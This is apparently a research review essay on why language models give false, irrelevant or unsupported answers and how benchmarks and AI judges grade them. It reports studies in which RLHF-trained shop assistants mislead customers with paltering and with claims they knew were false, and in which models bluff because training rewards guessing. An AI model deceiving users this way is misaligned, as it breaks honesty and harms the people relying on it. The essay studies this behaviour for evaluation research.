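Empty rhetoric and unverified claims are quite different failures. Empty rhetoric is padding, while an unverified claim lacks support but might still be true and relevant.

The main experiment used a simulated shop in which an assistant advised customers. The researchers varied only whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, knew that it lacked the feature, or didn't know either way. They compared small Llama models before and after *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which here rewarded the assistant for satisfying the user immediately. The figures below show how often Llama 3 8B told the customer that the product had the feature, as a share of conversations.

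| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The model still claimed the feature less often when it had information that the product lacked it, so it was not wholly indifferent to the truth.

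In the shop, paltering rose most, by 57.8%, while unverified claims rose by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. On the researchers' own set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, these four kinds of bullshit rose by only 7.9% to 9.9%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Both models were small and the training rewarded first impressions, so the results show what such training can do, not how much it affects every chatbot.

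Paltering was also the most harmful kind after training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind reduced the value people got from their purchases, holding the others fixed. The coefficient for paltering went from −0.49 before training to −0.89 after, while the coefficient for unverified claims stayed roughly the same, going from −0.58 to −0.53. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after training. A score that deducted equally for all irrelevant or unhelpful text would not distinguish text that misleads people from text that only wastes their time.

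### Telling evasion from incompetence

An evaluator who sees only the question and the remark about tyres cannot tell why the model made it. The model might be concealing the worn brakes, or it might have misread the question, retrieved the wrong page of the service record, or learned to produce irrelevant facts because a training reward counted them as accurate. Human readers can't reliably tell either. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label the four kinds of bullshit, agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority label in 70% to 90% of cases, but a majority label means little when people agree so poorly. When at least 80% of people agreed, the judge matched them every time, so some cases are clear.

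Better evidence comes from changing the facts while keeping the question the same. Suppose buyers ask two car-selling models about a car's brakes, and both models have its full service record. Model F states the condition of the brakes in 95 of 100 conversations when they are good and in 30 of 100 when they are worn. Model G does so in 60 of 100 either way. Model G is bad at answering questions, but incompetence is a poor explanation for Model F, which can answer this one and mostly doesn't when the answer is unwelcome.

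Model F might simply have trouble understanding records of worn brakes. To rule that out, the evaluator can give it the same record and have it advise the buyer. If it now reports the wear, it understood the record the first time, and the change in whom it was serving made the difference. Liang and colleagues made a similar change by telling assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. All four kinds of bullshit became more common. In GPT-4o-mini, paltering rose by 9.7% and unverified claims by 26.1%.

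Asking a follow-up question is easier but gives weaker evidence. A model that gives the right answer when the buyer asks "And the brakes?" evidently had the information, but it may have needed the clearer wording. The evaluator would have to check whether the model needs a second question more often when the brakes are worn than when they are sound.

None of these tests shows that a model represents the buyer's false belief and aims to cause it. Model F may have learned that conversations go better when it leaves out bad news, without representing what the buyer will conclude. *Truthful AI* dealt with the same difficulty for false statements by considering whether they had been selected for the speaker's benefit, and that standard also applies to misleading truths. If a model's omissions reliably favour the seller, a buyer has reason not to trust it, whatever the model intends.

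## Whether the three failures have different causes

To tell whether a car-selling model is evasive or merely incompetent, an evaluator can change the state of the brakes and keep the question the same. Researchers can look for the causes of false, irrelevant and unwarranted answers in a similar way. Truth, relevance and support are logically independent, but a single fault in a model might still produce all three failures. Separate causes would be more likely if:

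- the failures occur apart in practice, so that the models that are most often wrong are not always the most overconfident or the most often off the point;
- the failures leave different traces inside the model;
- changing one suspected cause changes one failure and leaves the others roughly as they were.

The first kind of evidence is weak by itself, because the same fault can show up differently in different models. Internal traces are better evidence, but a trace may be a by-product that has no effect on the answer. The most convincing evidence is an experiment in which an intervention affects only one failure, especially if a different intervention affects only another.

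Whether a claim is false depends on the world, so researchers can only find mechanisms inside a model that tend to produce false claims, not a mechanism for falsity itself. There are several such mechanisms.

### False answers from error-free training data

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate the statistics of a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if the text contains none. There are trivial exceptions, such as a model that always says "I don't know" or one that recites its training text. These make no errors, but they imitate the language as a whole poorly.

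The proof compares generating valid statements with recognising them. Suppose there are V valid statements and E plausible errors. Someone mixes the two, drawing half the examples from the valid training text and half at random from the errors, and asks a classifier to sort them. Any language model can do this job if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ E. Then

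error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V ÷ E − δ,

where δ is the model's miscalibration at that threshold.

Twice the misclassification rate is the share of valid text that the model rates too low plus the share of errors that it rates too high. The model generates the errors it rates too high at least as often as their share of all errors, because each has a probability above the threshold of 1 ÷ E. For the valid text rated too low, a calibrated model gives statements at or below the threshold the same total probability as their share of the training text. There are only V valid statements, so they can account for at most V ÷ E of this total, and errors must make up the rest.

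A calibrated model that cannot recognise valid statements will therefore generate invalid ones. Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person's name to a date, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model has never seen using a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of examples that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With the theorem's correction terms, the guaranteed minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model and 100 million training examples is about 18%.

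On this argument, falsity is separate from miscalibration, since the model makes these errors while its probabilities are right on average. The separation is less clear in what users read, because a model may give each possible birthday a suitably low probability, then pick one and state it without hedging.

Misconceptions have a different cause. If the training text repeats a myth many times, the model has plenty of data about the subject but learns the wrong thing from it. Kalai and colleagues list this as a separate factor, "garbage in, garbage out", and note that later training reduces some of these errors, including conspiracy theories.

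They also describe errors that come from a poor model rather than poor data. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. One obstacle is that models receive the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. More facts about the world would not fix the miscount, whereas a document that gives someone's birthday would fix a wrong answer about the date.

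### Stable and unstable errors

A small change to the prompt may change a model's answer if the model is guessing, but should not if it has learned a misconception. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, using several versions of each prompt. They measured *ambiguity*, the share of questions on which a model's choice differed between at least two versions. The table compares TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, with Med-HALT, a medical benchmark.

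| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 20.1% | 22.9% | 29.0% | 52.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 20.3% | 19.6% | 28.2% | 50.1% |
| Bloom 7.1B | 23.2% | 18.4% | 28.5% | 56.4% |
| OPT 30B | 22.6% | 23.4% | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 31.0% |

Accuracy on Med-HALT typically varied by well under one percentage point between versions, but four of these five models changed their answers to at least half the questions. About as many answers became right as became wrong. Earlier researchers saw that accuracy was stable and did not examine individual questions.

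Ganesh and colleagues call an answer stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt agree at least 80% of the time. For instance, a model that picks the same option in nine versions out of ten, and another option in the tenth, has an agreement of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, just above the threshold. With eight out of ten, agreement falls to 0.68. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while unstable answers were far more common on Med-HALT. Only 15% to 20% of answers on the two benchmarks were both correct and stable, so some of the models' correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

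The researchers then tested whether the averages of four common hallucination-detection scores differed between right and wrong answers, and between stable and unstable ones. Across three benchmarks, stable and unstable answers differed significantly in eleven of twelve comparisons. Right and wrong answers differed significantly in only six of twelve, none of them on TruthfulQA. Comparing averages may understate how well the scores work on single answers, but we should still expect a score based on a model's uncertainty to miss a myth that the model repeats every time.

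Giving the models passages from Wikipedia made more answers stably correct, but it also turned many stable errors into unstable ones. The search found different passages for different wordings of the same question, so an unstable answer can come from the search as well as from gaps in what the model learned.

Part of the difference between the two benchmarks may come from what the researchers shuffled, which was the answer options on Med-HALT and the worked examples in the prompt on TruthfulQA. Comparing models within Med-HALT avoids this problem. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both about 35% accurate, but the Llama 2 model changed its answer on about 60% of questions and the Llama 3 model on 31%. These models are old and the tests are all multiple choice, so the results do not show how often current chatbots guess.

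### Errors despite knowledge

A model that gives unstable answers may lack the fact, or it may have learned the fact but fail to produce it reliably. *HACK* tries to separate these cases by sorting errors according to the model's knowledge and certainty.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

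The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers counted a model as having the knowledge if all six answers matched the reference answer, and as lacking it if none did. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between. They then repeated the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times, using different prompts, such as ones that instructed the model to be truthful, included a hesitant user, or set a scene in which a weak student has to answer.

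The models got between 3.7% and 6.4% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and between 7.1% and 13.9% of those from Natural Questions. Even harmless prompts led to such errors. Llama had correctly given the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but it said "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

The researchers checked whether the two groups of errors differed by using *steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers. They averaged the activity separately for correct answers and for errors, then pushed the model's activity from the error average towards the correct-answer average. This adds no facts, so it should help only when the model already has them. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made when the model had the relevant knowledge, but only 5% to 7% of those made when it didn't.

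This is good evidence that false answers have at least two causes, because the same kind of intervention worked considerably better on one group than on the other. But the separation is far from clean. Steering failed to correct about four in five of the errors made despite knowledge, and the small gains in the other group suggest that six wrong answers do not always mean the fact is absent from the model.

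Certainty varied separately from knowledge. Of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, between 9% and 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the figure was 39.6% using the probability of the first token and 20.0% using semantic entropy. Many correct answers also came with low certainty, so uncertainty and error did not always occur together.

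The confident errors tended to recur on the same questions under different prompts, so they were not just noise. For Mistral on Natural Questions, again measuring certainty by first-token probability, the overlap between prompts averaged 40.6%, compared with 13.6% for random samples of its errors. Methods that make a model abstain when it is uncertain did well on errors overall but poorly on these. A detector trained on the model's internal activity lost much less performance on them, which suggests that the activity contains a sign of error that the measures of certainty miss.

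Later training seems to affect certainty more directly. Of the errors the original Mistral model made despite knowing the answer, about 20% had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of such errors had a probability of at least 0.9. This fits Moon's finding that training on preferences increases overconfidence, though the comparison does not isolate confidence training from everything else in that stage.

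### Internal signals for true, false and neither

A model might have separate internal signals for "this is false" and "I have no grounds either way". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, looked for such signals in 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families.

They used *probes*, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A typical truth probe has only two labels and reads only the last token of a statement. It must call everything true or false, so it has no place for a statement about which the model has learned nothing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define three cases, writing K for what the model has learned and φ for the statement:

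- *true*: K gives φ a probability above some threshold;
- *false*: K gives the denial of φ a probability above some threshold;
- *neither*: both probabilities fall below their thresholds.

The three datasets contain about 22,700 statements on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half are negated, so that a probe cannot succeed just by detecting the word "not". The statements labelled "neither" use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

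Their method, sAwMIL, reads every token of a statement. It first finds the tokens that best separate one label from the others, then trains a probe on those tokens. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the words before "Latvia" don't determine whether the statement is true, so the method looks for the signal in the final word. A combined classifier uses three such probes, one for each label. Conformal prediction then converts its scores into a set of labels that should include the right one at a chosen rate. A set with two labels indicates an uncertain prediction.

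The two-label probes often confidently classed statements about invented places as true or false. Asking the models directly also worked unevenly, because they tended to overuse one label (Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often). sAwMIL transferred best to subjects it had not been trained on, which suggests that it detects something more general than the vocabulary of one dataset.

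Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. If a model stored truth and falsehood on one scale, the directions for true and false would be exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with the *effective rank*, which is 1 if the two directions lie on a single line and 2 if they are fully independent. It was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for a simpler three-label probe. A model can therefore have weak evidence for a statement without having strong evidence against it.

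They also tested whether the "true" direction affects what models write. They gave a model the beginning of a statement, pushed its internal activity forwards or backwards along that direction, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of equal length. The random ending was needed because a push might change the probability of every ending. The extra effect on the correct ending, in units of the leftover variation in the measurements, was 0.439 across the 48 combinations of model and dataset. The simplest older probe scored 0.155. Another older probe scored 0.411, so a direction can affect the output nearly as much and still classify statements less reliably.

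The steering test shows that the "true" direction influences the output somewhat. The researchers did not steer along the "neither" direction, so we don't know whether that signal causes a model to hedge or abstain. They tested only models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on simple statements that relate two things. The invented names stand in for things a model has not learned, but they are also strange strings of letters, so part of the "neither" signal may reflect how unfamiliar the words look. A real but obscure town might not produce it.

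The probes also classify statements a model reads, without explaining the errors it makes. If a model sincerely repeats a misconception, its internal activity should look as it does for a true statement, so the "false" signal would be more useful for catching lies than honest mistakes.

*HalluSAE* (2026) found that different kinds of error were associated with different internal features. Two features were active when a model substituted a wrong number, and two others when it substituted the wrong person or thing. This suggests that false answers can be divided further, though a feature that is active during an error may not have caused it.

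### A default of not answering

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides more direct evidence about why a model sometimes answers without grounds. In experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers traced how groups of internal features influence one another and found a circuit, active by default, that makes the model say it has too little information. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress this circuit and the model answers. The unknown name "Michael Batkin" does not suppress it, so the model declines.

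The researchers then switched on the features for a known answer, and the model said that Michael Batkin plays chess. It had learned nothing new about Batkin, so missing knowledge cannot explain why it declined to answer before the change but invented an answer after it.

Something similar can happen without any intervention. If the model has learned a person's name but little else about them, familiarity with the name may switch off the default refusal, and the model generates a plausible but invented answer. Such an error requires both a missing fact and a false sign of familiarity. Supplying the fact or restoring the refusal would prevent the error, but only supplying the fact would give the user an answer.

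Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Other models may also work differently. Earlier researchers had found a similar default of abstaining in Gemma 2, but *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3 1.7B attempts an answer by default and abstains only as a special case. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended, so the model seems to have learned one reason to decline. The study suggests that the default depends on training after pretraining.

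### Distraction and misread instructions

There is less evidence on irrelevant answers, partly because researchers tend to study related problems instead. In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 9,448 items to find the stage at which a model fails. It separates wrong knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. These are the error rates for four of the 24 models they tested.

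| Model | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.8% | 6.2% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Of the four models, Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest errors from wrong knowledge but was the worst at following instructions. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at following instructions but made about twice as many errors as the others when knowledge was missing. Across all the models, rankings on wrong knowledge agreed most with rankings on reasoning and least with rankings on following instructions. The failures are therefore partly independent of each other.

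Wu and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained on worked mathematics problems.

| Version | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 43.2% | 12.0% | 35.3% | 95.0% |
| Instruction training | 38.6% | 11.8% | 33.8% | 95.2% |
| Mathematics training | 67.0% | 29.6% | 61.9% | 89.1% |

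They read these results as trade-offs between separate parts of the process. But the mathematics training made the other three kinds of error much more common, which could mean that narrow training damaged the model in general. Instruction training reduced errors from wrong knowledge by 4.5 percentage points and errors in following instructions by only 1.5. If each kind of training acted on its own component, instruction training should have reduced errors in following instructions more. The experiment does not meet the standard of changing one failure without changing the others.

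*PRISM* has a more basic limitation as evidence about relevance. Its instruction tasks require things like a certain length, valid JSON (a data format), a particular language or no commas. A model that uses a comma when told not to has disobeyed the user, but it may still have answered the question well.

Wu and colleagues come closer to the question of relevance when they examine misleading context. In their examples, a model with no knowledge of its own concentrated its attention on the wrong words in a deceptive passage and drew a confident but false conclusion. When a model had learned something wrong and the prompt contained the correct evidence, its attention was more spread out, and it gave the answer it had memorised. This evidence is suggestive at best, because attention maps show which words a model weighted, not whether those words decided the answer. In both cases the model gave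 a false answer to the right question, so material that distracts a model need not make its answer irrelevant.

Wu and colleagues also report that refusing takes more computation than not refusing, and suggest that a model does more cross-checking when it refuses. The increase was about 6.3% in all four models they measured, which ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A slightly longer text would produce the same pattern, because a model of this type does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. The result is therefore poor evidence that inventing an answer is easier for a model than refusing.

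An answer can also miss the point because the question was unclear. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and a model that answers about mobiles. Every statement in the reply could be true and well supported. Asking the user which phones they meant would help, but teaching the model more about mobiles would not. The GLM-5 system at TREC also failed with no obvious gap in knowledge when it was told to add a citation and replaced a whole report with a single corrected sentence.

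### Could missing knowledge explain all three?

There is a good argument that the three failures are mostly one problem. Suppose a user asks for the exact date when work on the Eiffel Tower finished, but the model has learned only the year, 1889. Its answer may depend on what training rewarded.

| What training rewarded | Likely answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, with no penalty for wrong ones | "14 July 1889." | False and unwarranted |
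| The same, with a lucky guess | "31 March 1889." | Unwarranted |
| True statements, whether or not they help | "It is a wrought-iron tower." | Irrelevant |
| Right answers and admissions of ignorance | "In 1889, but I don't know the day." | None |

All four answers begin with the same missing fact. The first row is the familiar case where guessing scores better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam, and argue that most people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, while models are always in exam conditions. Their scoring rule penalises wrong answers, which is meant to change the second step without supplying the missing fact.

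The argument can even cover the misunderstanding about phones, since the model didn't know what the user meant. It also fits the different defaults in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3 1.7B, where one model tends to decline when it lacks knowledge and the other tends to try. The results from the simulated shop in *Machine Bullshit* fit too, since training for immediate user satisfaction made unverified claims, misleading truths and empty rhetoric all more common. Failures of warrant and relevance can therefore share a cause in the rewards used for training.

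But this explanation already has two causes. The model lacks the knowledge to give a good answer, and the reward affects what it does instead. A developer could fix either one without fixing the other, for example by supplying the date without changing the model's habit of guessing.

A model can also give a false answer when it has the right knowledge. Llama had the right answer about Greenland and still said "Arctic fox". In the shop, the same training also made the assistant much more likely to claim a feature that it knew the product lacked, so better information would not have prevented those false claims.

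## How reference answers, AI judges and human raters mix the three up

If false, irrelevant and unsupported answers have at least partly different causes, a developer needs to know which kind a model is producing. Graders often lose that information. Many benchmarks compare a model's answer with a short stored reference and record only a yes or no for "hallucination". One sentence in the grader's instructions can change whether a true answer gets that label.

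### Two rules for one label

Valjakka and colleagues set out two rules that graders apply, often without stating which one they mean. Take an answer containing claims c, and a reference R. The *support rule*, which the researchers call reference faithfulness, flags the answer if

R ⊭ c for at least one claim c.

In other words, the reference has to support everything in the answer. The *truth rule*, which they call factual correctness, flags the answer only if, for at least one claim c,

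R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific factual claim and is false.

Suppose the question is when work on the Eiffel Tower finished, and the stored reference is "1889".

| Answer | Support rule | Truth rule |
|---|---|---|
| "1889." | Pass | Pass |
| "1887." | Flag | Flag |
| "14 July 1889." | Flag | Flag |
| "31 March 1889." | Flag | Pass |
| "It is a wrought-iron tower." | Flag | Pass |

Valjakka and colleagues concentrate on cases like "31 March 1889", but the same definitions also apply to the remark about wrought iron. The remark is a hallucination under the support rule and has nothing wrong with it under the truth rule. Neither classification shows that it fails to answer the question.

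The truth rule partly tests agreement with the reference, because any answer that contradicts the reference fails, even a true one. If the reference wrongly gave the year as 1890, the rule would flag the correct year.

The better rule depends on the task. Valjakka and colleagues accept that support is often the right thing to measure when a model summarises a document or answers from retrieved text. They object to measuring it on open questions, where the reference may be one word long and nobody meant it to contain every true thing a model might say.

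### Seven AI judges under both rules

To see how much the choice matters, they took 300 questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts). Three small open models answered each question. One person labelled all 900 answers by the truth rule, looking things up when the reference didn't settle a claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of them and agreed on 271.

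Two graders can agree often by luck, so the researchers report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two people scored 0.808.

Seven AI judges then labelled the answers twice, once with a prompt stating the support rule and once with a prompt stating the truth rule. The difference between the two prompts is clearest for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The human annotator flagged 153 of the 300 answers written by Mistral 7B. The published counts imply that GPT-5.4 flagged 297 under the support rule. It agreed with the human on 156 answers, or 52%. But a grader who flagged 99% of answers at random would agree with the human about 51% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.021. Under the truth rule, GPT-5.4 flagged 176 answers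 and agreed with the human on 243, for a kappa of 0.619.

The table gives the results for all seven judges on Mistral's answers. A false alarm is an answer that only the judge flagged, and a miss is one that only the human flagged.

| Judge | Kappa, support rule | False alarms / misses | Kappa, truth rule | False alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 144 / 0 | 0.619 | 40 / 17 |
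| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 117 / 2 | 0.626 | 32 / 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 72 / 19 | 0.601 | 23 / 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 28 / 18 | 0.706 | 24 / 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.378 | 60 / 33 | 0.496 | 15 / 61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.213 | 89 / 28 | 0.428 | 34 / 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.278 | 65 / 43 | 0.218 | 2 / 117 |

GPT-5.4's near-zero kappa doesn't mean it is a poor judge, because it seems to have followed its instructions, while the human answered a different question. The support prompt instructed it to treat the reference as the truth and use no outside knowledge, and nearly everything Mistral wrote went beyond the few words in the reference.

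Claude Opus 4.7's kappa hardly changed, rising from 0.712 to 0.764 and from 0.740 to 0.764 on the answers from the other two models. Apparently it tolerated true additions even when the prompt told it to flag them, though the researchers did not find out why. This tolerance would be a fault in a benchmark that requires strict support, so Claude is not necessarily the better judge. No human labelled the answers by the support rule, so we cannot tell from the study which judge applied that rule correctly.

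A further experiment tested whether extra material causes the false alarms. Another model cut 140 answers that both people had cleared down to their core, only deleting words. A human check removed two failures, leaving 138 pairs. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using the support rule, wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the short ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to cleared, and four went from cleared to flagged.

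Much of what the model deleted was padding. One answer opened by saying it came from a helpful and honest AI. Another, to a question about whether the model owned a gun only for self-defence, went on to offer an overview of the debate on gun ownership. A reader might fairly call such text irrelevant. The support rule counts it as a "hallucination", which people reading the benchmark's results would probably take to mean that the model had said something untrue. Extra material doesn't explain every flag, though, since GPT-5-mini still flagged almost a quarter of the shortened answers.

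The human labels have weaknesses too. They come mainly from one person, and 258 of the 900 answers were cut off by a length limit. Under the truth rule, the three best judges disagreed with that person on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers and 18% to 19% of the longest complete ones. Longer answers give a grader more to check, so these figures may understate how hard it is to grade current chatbots' long replies.

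### Grading by shared words

Older automatic graders score answers without checking whether they are true or supported. *ROUGE-L* finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then combines the fraction of the answer's words in that sequence with the fraction of the reference's words in it. If the reference is "1889", the true answer "Work on the Eiffel Tower finished on 31 March 1889" matches on only one of its ten words and scores about 0.18. If the reference is "Work finished in March 1889", the false answer "Work finished in March 1887" matches on four of its five words and scores 0.8.

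Several studies of hallucination detectors have counted an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.3 or 0.5, cut-offs that would reject the true answer and accept the false one. On the 900 human-labelled answers, the cut-offs that agreed best with the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, but even at those cut-offs kappa was no higher than 0.483.

A classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another did worse at its standard setting, with kappas between 0.025 and 0.053. Over 98% of its errors were false alarms, which is what a machine would produce if it applied the support rule literally.

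Researchers use these labels to decide which detection methods work, so a detector that correctly clears a true but detailed answer is marked wrong if that answer was labelled a hallucination. In the original study of semantic entropy, GPT-4 judged whether each sentence-length answer meant the same as the expected one, while the researchers marked each claim in the longer biographies true or false by hand. The study's results on the two kinds of text therefore concern slightly different failures.

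### Eight classes of answer

Giving graders more than two labels keeps more information. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) defines eight. One of its examples is a request to name three cities in Europe. Here is an answer for each label, supposing the reference answer is "Paris, Rome, Madrid".

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome, Madrid |
| Equivalent | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain |
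| Alternative-correct | Berlin, Vienna, Oslo |
| Overinclusive-valid | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals |
| Partial | Paris and Rome |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo |
| Invalid | Tokyo, Lima, Cairo |
| Contradictory | Europe has no cities |

The classes run from best to worst, with the top three roughly equal. Separating true additions from false ones directly addresses the problem with the support rule, since "which are all capitals" and "and Cairo" both go beyond the reference. The classes handle relevance less well. Yotkova and colleagues expect a valid addition to be relevant as well as accurate, so a true but irrelevant one has no obvious class. A reply about wrought iron would presumably count as "invalid", along with false answers.

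They also built a score, *Context-Aware Precision* or CAP, to place answers on this scale automatically. A small model first turns the question and each answer into a statement, such as "Paris, Rome and Madrid are three cities in Europe". A classifier then estimates the probability that one statement follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. For a step from statement a to statement b,

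D(a → b) = P(b follows) + 0.3 × P(neither),

and the score of a predicted answer p against the reference g is

CAP = 0.85 × D(g → p) + 0.15 × D(p → g).

The researchers chose the weights by trying several on held-out data. The consequences are clearest with a classifier that always outputs full certainty and has no information beyond the two statements.

| Answer | Does it follow from the reference? | Does the reference follow from it? | CAP |
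|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Partial | Yes | Neither | 0.895 |
| True addition | Neither | Yes | 0.405 |
| False addition on which the reference is silent | Neither | Yes | 0.405 |
| Different but correct | Neither | Neither | 0.30 |

This idealised CAP cannot distinguish a true addition from a false one, because the reference supports neither. A classifier can do better only by using facts it learned in training, or when an addition happens to contradict the reference.

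Yotkova and colleagues took pairs of answers from different classes and counted how often CAP scored the better one higher, where guessing would give 50%. CAP ranked equivalent answers above invalid ones 92.63% of the time, but true additions above false ones only 69.48% of the time. Older measures did worse on true and false additions, and the best of them, COMET, got 41.61%. CAP ranked true additions above partial answers, as the scale requires, just 16.34% of the time.

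The test answers are also artificial. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each one to fit an assigned class, for 8,827 examples based on school and university questions. People relabelled 1,638 of them and agreed fairly well with the intended class (kappa 0.779), but only one person labelled each example.

Real answers had a very different mix. People classified about 1,000 answers from each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 8B, and found 552 correct answers with true additions and 29 with false ones. A grader who penalised every addition to a correct answer in this sample would have wrongly penalised a true one about 19 times out of 20. The prompt had asked for short answers without elaboration, so the ratio may not hold for ordinary chat.

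### Whether one ordering suits every use

Ranking the classes in a single order is a further, more doubtful step. The scale puts a partial answer above a complete answer with a false addition. That makes sense for a patient asking which medicines to avoid with a prescription, if the false addition is that a dangerous drug is safe. It makes less sense for an engineer who wants every possible cause of a fault and will test each one, because a missing cause would hurt her more than a wrong one she can rule out in five minutes.

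True information that a model adds doesn't clearly belong to any class either, because some readers want it and others don't, as with the benign hallucinations in *FaithBench*. "I don't know" has no class of its own, and if it counts as invalid, it gets the same grade as an invented answer.

Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge that users may want to reorder neighbouring classes, such as partial answers and valid additions. They call the ordering a design choice and argue that every judgement of correctness involves one. That seems right, but it is a reason to publish the number of answers in each class and let readers choose the order. The eight labels show what went wrong with an answer, but when they are reduced to a score between 0 and 1, readers can no longer tell an incomplete answer from one with made-up content.

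### AI judges that confuse their criteria

Developers often ask an AI judge for several scores, one per criterion. This helps only if the judge distinguishes between the criteria. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that it might not. They had GPT-3.5 rate news summaries from SummEval, a collection with human ratings, for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. In SummEval, consistency means not contradicting the source article, and relevance means keeping its important content.

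GPT-3.5's scores on the four criteria were much more strongly correlated with each other than human experts' scores were. Its ratings on one criterion could match the experts' ratings on a different criterion better than their ratings on the same one. GPT-3.5 may have been mixing the criteria together, since its written explanations also commented on other qualities when the prompt asked about fluency.

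Scores for different qualities can correlate even when a judge isn't confusing them, because good writers may produce summaries that are both fluent and accurate. Hu and colleagues therefore designed 18 ways to damage a text, each meant to affect one quality and leave unrelated ones alone. For instance, they took a summary in which Brian advises Josh on buying a tablet and added that Brian had long experience of reviewing gadgets. The source doesn't support this addition, so it should lower the score for factual support but not the score for grammar. They report that even GPT-4 confused criteria. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result suggests what to test for in current judges but doesn't establish how they perform.

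In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two newer judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B, score all 1,600 SummEval summaries on the same four criteria. They recorded each judge's internal activity just before it gave its score and used a *sparse autoencoder* to split that activity into many separate features. They then found the features that were active more often on summaries the experts had rated well, or on those they had rated badly, and trained a simple probe to predict the experts' rating from a few dozen of these features.

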